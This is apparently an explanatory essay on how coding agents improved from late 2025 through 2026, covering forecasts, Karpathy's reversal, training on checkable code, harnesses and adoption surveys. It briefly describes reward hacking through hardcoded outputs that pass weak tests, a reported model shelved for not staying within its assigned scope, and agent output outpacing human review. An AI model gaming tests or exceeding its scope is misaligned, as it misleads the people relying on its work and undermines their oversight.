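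Others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's public evidence was incomplete, because Anthropic had redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress may slow again when spending stops rising so fast.

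The forecasts are also not independent of one another. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's time horizons for its April revision and on METR's study of Anthropic for its November revision, so an error by METR would have shifted several forecasts at once.

Hassabis shortened his estimate partly because agents had progressed, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In an April 2026 interview, he had still named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. His list overlaps a good deal with Karpathy's, yet he estimates two or three years, so a forecast depends on more than which abilities the forecaster thinks are missing. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

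Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, kept a much later date. In a debate with Kokotajlo, published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance that AI would rapidly improve itself to superintelligence within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil doubted that AI researchers could make such large gains with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Full automation is a far higher bar than a useful digital intern, so a median of 2040 does not imply that agents will take longer than Karpathy thought.

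### Karpathy's later view

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within two months of the interview. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) reported that in January he said they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him as writing that, with some caveats, they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) that he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May.

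Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal, which it was for programming. It counts against the intuition behind the ten-year estimate, because Karpathy had not foreseen so large a change only a few weeks before it happened. His argument about the march of nines is mostly unaffected. A coding agent that goes from failing often to usually succeeding may only have reached its first nine, and by his account each further nine takes the same amount of work.

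In October 2026, a year after the interview, he estimated that perhaps 5,000 people had access to the strongest systems inside the AI companies. With those systems, he suggested, tasks that might once have taken some of the most experienced professionals years now took weeks. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quoted him as saying that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", while a few felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He also worried that thousands of agents working together produced more than people could review, which matters for any job that relies on human checking for its last few nines of reliability. He did not give a new estimate to replace the ten years.

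## How coding agents improved after November 2025, and what still fails

When Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate, he was still typing most of his own code. In November 2025 he did about 80 percent of his programming by hand, and by December agents were doing about 80 percent, The Decoder reported. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网. Futurum Group's *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* quotes his guess that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the past year's tools properly. By March he had stopped typing code altogether, according to Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026).

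Other programmers noticed the same change, and most of them date it to November. That month the unofficial title of best model changed hands five times and ended with Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work", so programmers no longer spent most of the day fixing the agents' mistakes. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known writer on software design, singles out Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. He also quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

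Some developers who took up coding agents had been sceptics. At the start of 2025 the developer Nolan Lawson thought language models were amusing toys, unfit for real software. A year later, Lawson (2026) estimated in *AI tribalism* that Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of his code. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy and who cleaned up and converted a friend's difficult data set for fun, a job for which he would once have charged $350,000.

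### How far to trust the testimonies

Programmers' impressions had been wrong before, most clearly in METR's first trial, where AI slowed down developers who believed it had saved them time. Karpathy is unlikely to be wrong about whether he or an agent types his code, because people can observe a change in what they do more easily than a change in their speed. But a change of habit is weak evidence of a benefit, since most developers in that trial kept using Cursor afterwards despite the slowdown.

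The Christmas break probably made the change look more sudden than it was. Fowler points out that it gave people who had been too busy for AI a couple of weeks to try the new models, and some of them may have discovered several months of progress at once. Some of the enthusiasm also faded. Willison started several very ambitious projects over the break, including a version of JavaScript written in Python that he later called buggy, slow and insecure, and he quietly retired many of them.

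The Decoder reported that the biggest effect for Karpathy was being able to do more, rather than working faster. Examples included projects that would not have been worth the effort before and code that he knew too little to write. He made these statements before he joined Anthropic in May 2026, so his employer's interests do not explain them.

One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 work alone for 14 hours on a software package that would take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. It built the package, and the computing cost $251. The human estimate is uncertain, but even two weeks is about 80 working hours. Together with METR's time horizons, this test makes it hard to attribute the reported improvement to enthusiasm alone, though neither measures how much time programmers saved in ordinary work.

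### Training on code that a program can check

Willison attributes the change to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models this way for most of 2025, often using the same harnesses that customers would later use.

For each task, the AI company prepares a faulty program, a description of the fault and a set of tests that a correct version passes. The model works on the program through a harness until it outputs a message that it has finished. Another program then runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. No person has to read the code, so a company can repeat this on as many tasks as it can prepare and pay for.

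This kind of training can teach working habits that nobody wrote down. Suppose the model stops after its first draft in half of its attempts, and 30 percent of those pass. In the other half it runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, and 50 percent of those pass. The average mark is 0.4. As in the example of the useless detours, each attempt counts by its mark minus the average, so a pass counts +0.6 and a failure −0.4. On average an attempt of the first kind counts

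0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.1

and an attempt of the second kind counts

0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1.

Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop early and more likely to try again. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's observation that models trained this way learn strategies for "going back and forth to figure things out". Recovering from mistakes was one of the more plausible candidates for an ability that agents lacked in 2025, and this training directly improves it.

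The method rewards only what the tests check. If the only test is to sort the numbers 3, 1 and 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* concludes that the quality of the checks matters as much as the model's ability to produce solutions.

Karpathy gives two reasons why the gains have concentrated in programming, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*. First, code and mathematics can be checked objectively, unlike good writing or sensible advice. Second, AI companies earn a lot from business software and computer security, so they put their effort there. If the second reason is right, agents for other office work lag partly because companies have not yet tried as hard to train them, which is not a limit of current methods.

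### What the harness added

Better harnesses kept agents working for longer. When a long task has nearly filled the context window, the harness summarises the history, keeps what seems most important and starts a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. Programmers call this compaction. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, was the company's first model trained to work across several context windows in this way.

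Claude Code already summarised old steps, but OpenAI added this summarising to the training. If a model is trained on tasks that run over several context windows, a summary that loses something important, like those Patel complained about, will tend to lead to failed tests, so training should make such summaries rarer.

Other additions checked the agent's work before a person had to. Lawson writes a specification, refines it with Claude in a planning mode, and lets the agent write the code. Cursor's automatic reviewer, Bugbot, then finds faults that he says he would never have thought of. He passes them back to Claude, which fixes them. The agent still makes what he calls dumb mistakes, but fewer reach him.

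Agents also did best where good tests already existed. In December 2025, Willison used GPT-5.2 in Codex to translate JustHTML, a Python program that reads web pages, into JavaScript. He tried to put in as little effort as possible, and the translation took four and a half hours. Emil Stenström had built the original with agents working against a comprehensive set of public tests, which made mistakes easy to find.

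### Why a small gain changed how people work

The models' benchmark scores rose only slightly that autumn. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 77.9 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and the best score at the end of the year was 81 percent. In January, Willison (2026) suggested that the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

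A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. If she gives it to an agent, she spends 25 minutes explaining the task and checking the result. If the result is bad, she loses another 70 minutes, ten to find out that she can't save it and 60 to do the task herself. When the agent succeeds with probability p, the task takes her on average

25 + 70 × (1 − p) minutes,

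which is less than 60 only if p is above 50 percent.

Suppose she has ten tasks of this length. Two are easy for the agent, six are moderately difficult and two are hard. A new model raises the chance of success on each task by ten percentage points.

| Tasks | Success, old model | Her time using the agent | Success, new model | Her time using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 easy | 70% | 46 min | 80% | 39 min |
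| 6 middling | 45% | 63.5 min | 55% | 56.5 min |
| 2 hard | 20% | 81 min | 30% | 74 min |

With the old model, only the two easy tasks are worth giving to the agent, but the new model's ten-point gain raises that number to eight. Her agent use goes from 20 percent to 80 percent, as Karpathy's did.

But her total working time falls only from 572 minutes to 537, or about 6 percent. The six tasks she newly hands over are close to break-even, so each saves her only three and a half minutes. Programmers can therefore change how they work dramatically and get only slightly faster, which is a reason not to read Karpathy's percentages as a measure of productivity. Later improvements save more time. Another ten points would save her seven minutes on each of the eight tasks, or 56 minutes in total.

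A better harness can have the same effect as a better model. If the old model could run tests, and so find and repair half of its failures on the middling tasks, its success rate on them would rise from 45 to 72.5 percent and her average time would fall from 63.5 minutes to about 44.

### Whether the change needed a new idea

Lawson says he has no idea whether the model, reinforcement learning or the design of Claude Code was responsible. Outsiders can't separate these contributions, and AI companies may have used undisclosed techniques. But everything practitioners credit was in use before November 2025, including Claude Code and the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024.

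More of the same training and better harnesses seem to have been enough to turn coding agents that Karpathy found useless into agents that he used for most of his code. This counts against his October 2025 diagnosis, at least for programming. It is much weaker evidence about the other gaps on his list, because both explanations of the 2025 failures predicted progress on tasks that a program can check.

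The remaining mistakes fit this pattern. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that agents no longer made simple syntax errors and now made "subtle conceptual errors", like those of a hasty junior developer. He said they built on assumptions they had not checked, did not ask for clarification, did not object when they should have, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. Training on tests rewards a working program whatever its length, and it gives a model little reason to ask questions unless the training includes someone who answers them.

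### Altman's prediction, a year late

By January 2026, individuals could get a lot done with agents. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* describes how its writer used them in a single month to automate invoices, build a model that predicts American corn yields and replicate three machine-learning papers. He thought the agents met some definitions of AGI, "yet the world is mostly unchanged".

Altman had predicted that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. The consulting firm McKinsey asked about both in a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of organisations, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Here, "larger organisations" have annual revenues of at least $1 billion, and "operating profit" means earnings before interest and taxes.

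| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger organisations using agents at scale in at least one function | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisations doing so | about 22% | 22% |
| AI contributed to the organisation's operating profit | about 37% | 37% |
| Expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the next year | 32% | 39% |

Agents had spread in large companies, but the share of companies where AI raised profits had not grown. The share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant was also about the same as a year earlier, at about 6 percent. Job cuts were less common than expected. Roughly one in six respondents reported that AI had reduced the workforce, about half the share that had expected this in 2025.

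Profit is an imperfect test of Altman's prediction, which was about output. A company can produce more without earning more if it lowers its prices or spends the gain on AI. The survey also came only about six months after the November models, which gave companies little time to reorganise around them. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. In a passage Fonseca quotes in *LLM April Inflection Point*, Willison called April 2026 a second turning point because the cost of agents began to show then in large companies' budgets and AI companies' revenue. By late November 2026 Willison was counting three turning points in twelve months.

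Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product or feature because it could build one itself with coding agents. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but METR's trial found this kind of estimate unreliable.

The effect was larger inside the AI companies. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Agents there did take over some of the help colleagues had given each other.

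Running time is a poor measure of the work agents do, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. Anthropic's figures are also a poor measure. In an internal study published in October 2026, the company found that junior staff fell from 27 percent of technical hires in January 2025 to 9 percent in June 2026, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Code per engineer, sales per salesperson and contracts handled by the legal department all rose. Anthropic warned that it was growing fast and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the change in hiring.

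Altman's first claim had therefore come true by mid-2026 if "agents" means software to which companies delegate work at scale. His second had come true in few companies outside the AI industry. This fits Karpathy's remark in October 2026 that most professionals still saw only a modest uplift. He estimated that only about 20 million people, or 0.2 percent of the world's population, used the best commercial models professionally in fields like programming and mathematics. His figure is a guess, but Microsoft data cited by 凤凰网 also show limited use, with 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 using any generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

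### What agents still could not do alone

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Karpathy also used the word "intern", but OpenAI's definition does not require the system to learn on the job.

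The system also often needed human help. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention can be anything from a one-line hint to a rescue, so this figure doesn't measure how much human work the tasks still required. An AI system graded the tasks, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If the omitted tasks failed more often than the included ones, the agents' true success rates were lower than the published ones.

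High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents produced, which alone proves little because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

As agents did more work, people struggled to check it all. By August, agents at Anthropic ran for six times as many hours as the employees operating them. If checking an hour of an agent's work takes ten minutes, checking six hours takes an hour. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken some teams more than half of the working week. Tests and automatic reviewers reduce this burden only for the kinds of mistake they can detect. Business Today reported that Karpathy expected mathematicians to spend a long time on 722 manuscripts that an OpenAI model had written.

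Agents working unsupervised can also go beyond what they were asked to do. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

Some executives outside the companies that build the leading coding agents had expected faster progress. Meta planned a reorganisation in January and February 2026, when its executives were, in Mark Zuckerberg's words, "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code. In May it laid off about 10 percent of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. On 2 July Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months or more, according to *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters report carried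 by Aaj TV.

Zuckerberg was comparing agents with the expectations of those months, so his disappointment is compatible with steady progress. METR's measurements kept rising during the period he described. His disappointment does show the risk of predicting what agents will do for a company of tens of thousands of people from what they do for individual programmers. He expected Meta to see more significant benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.
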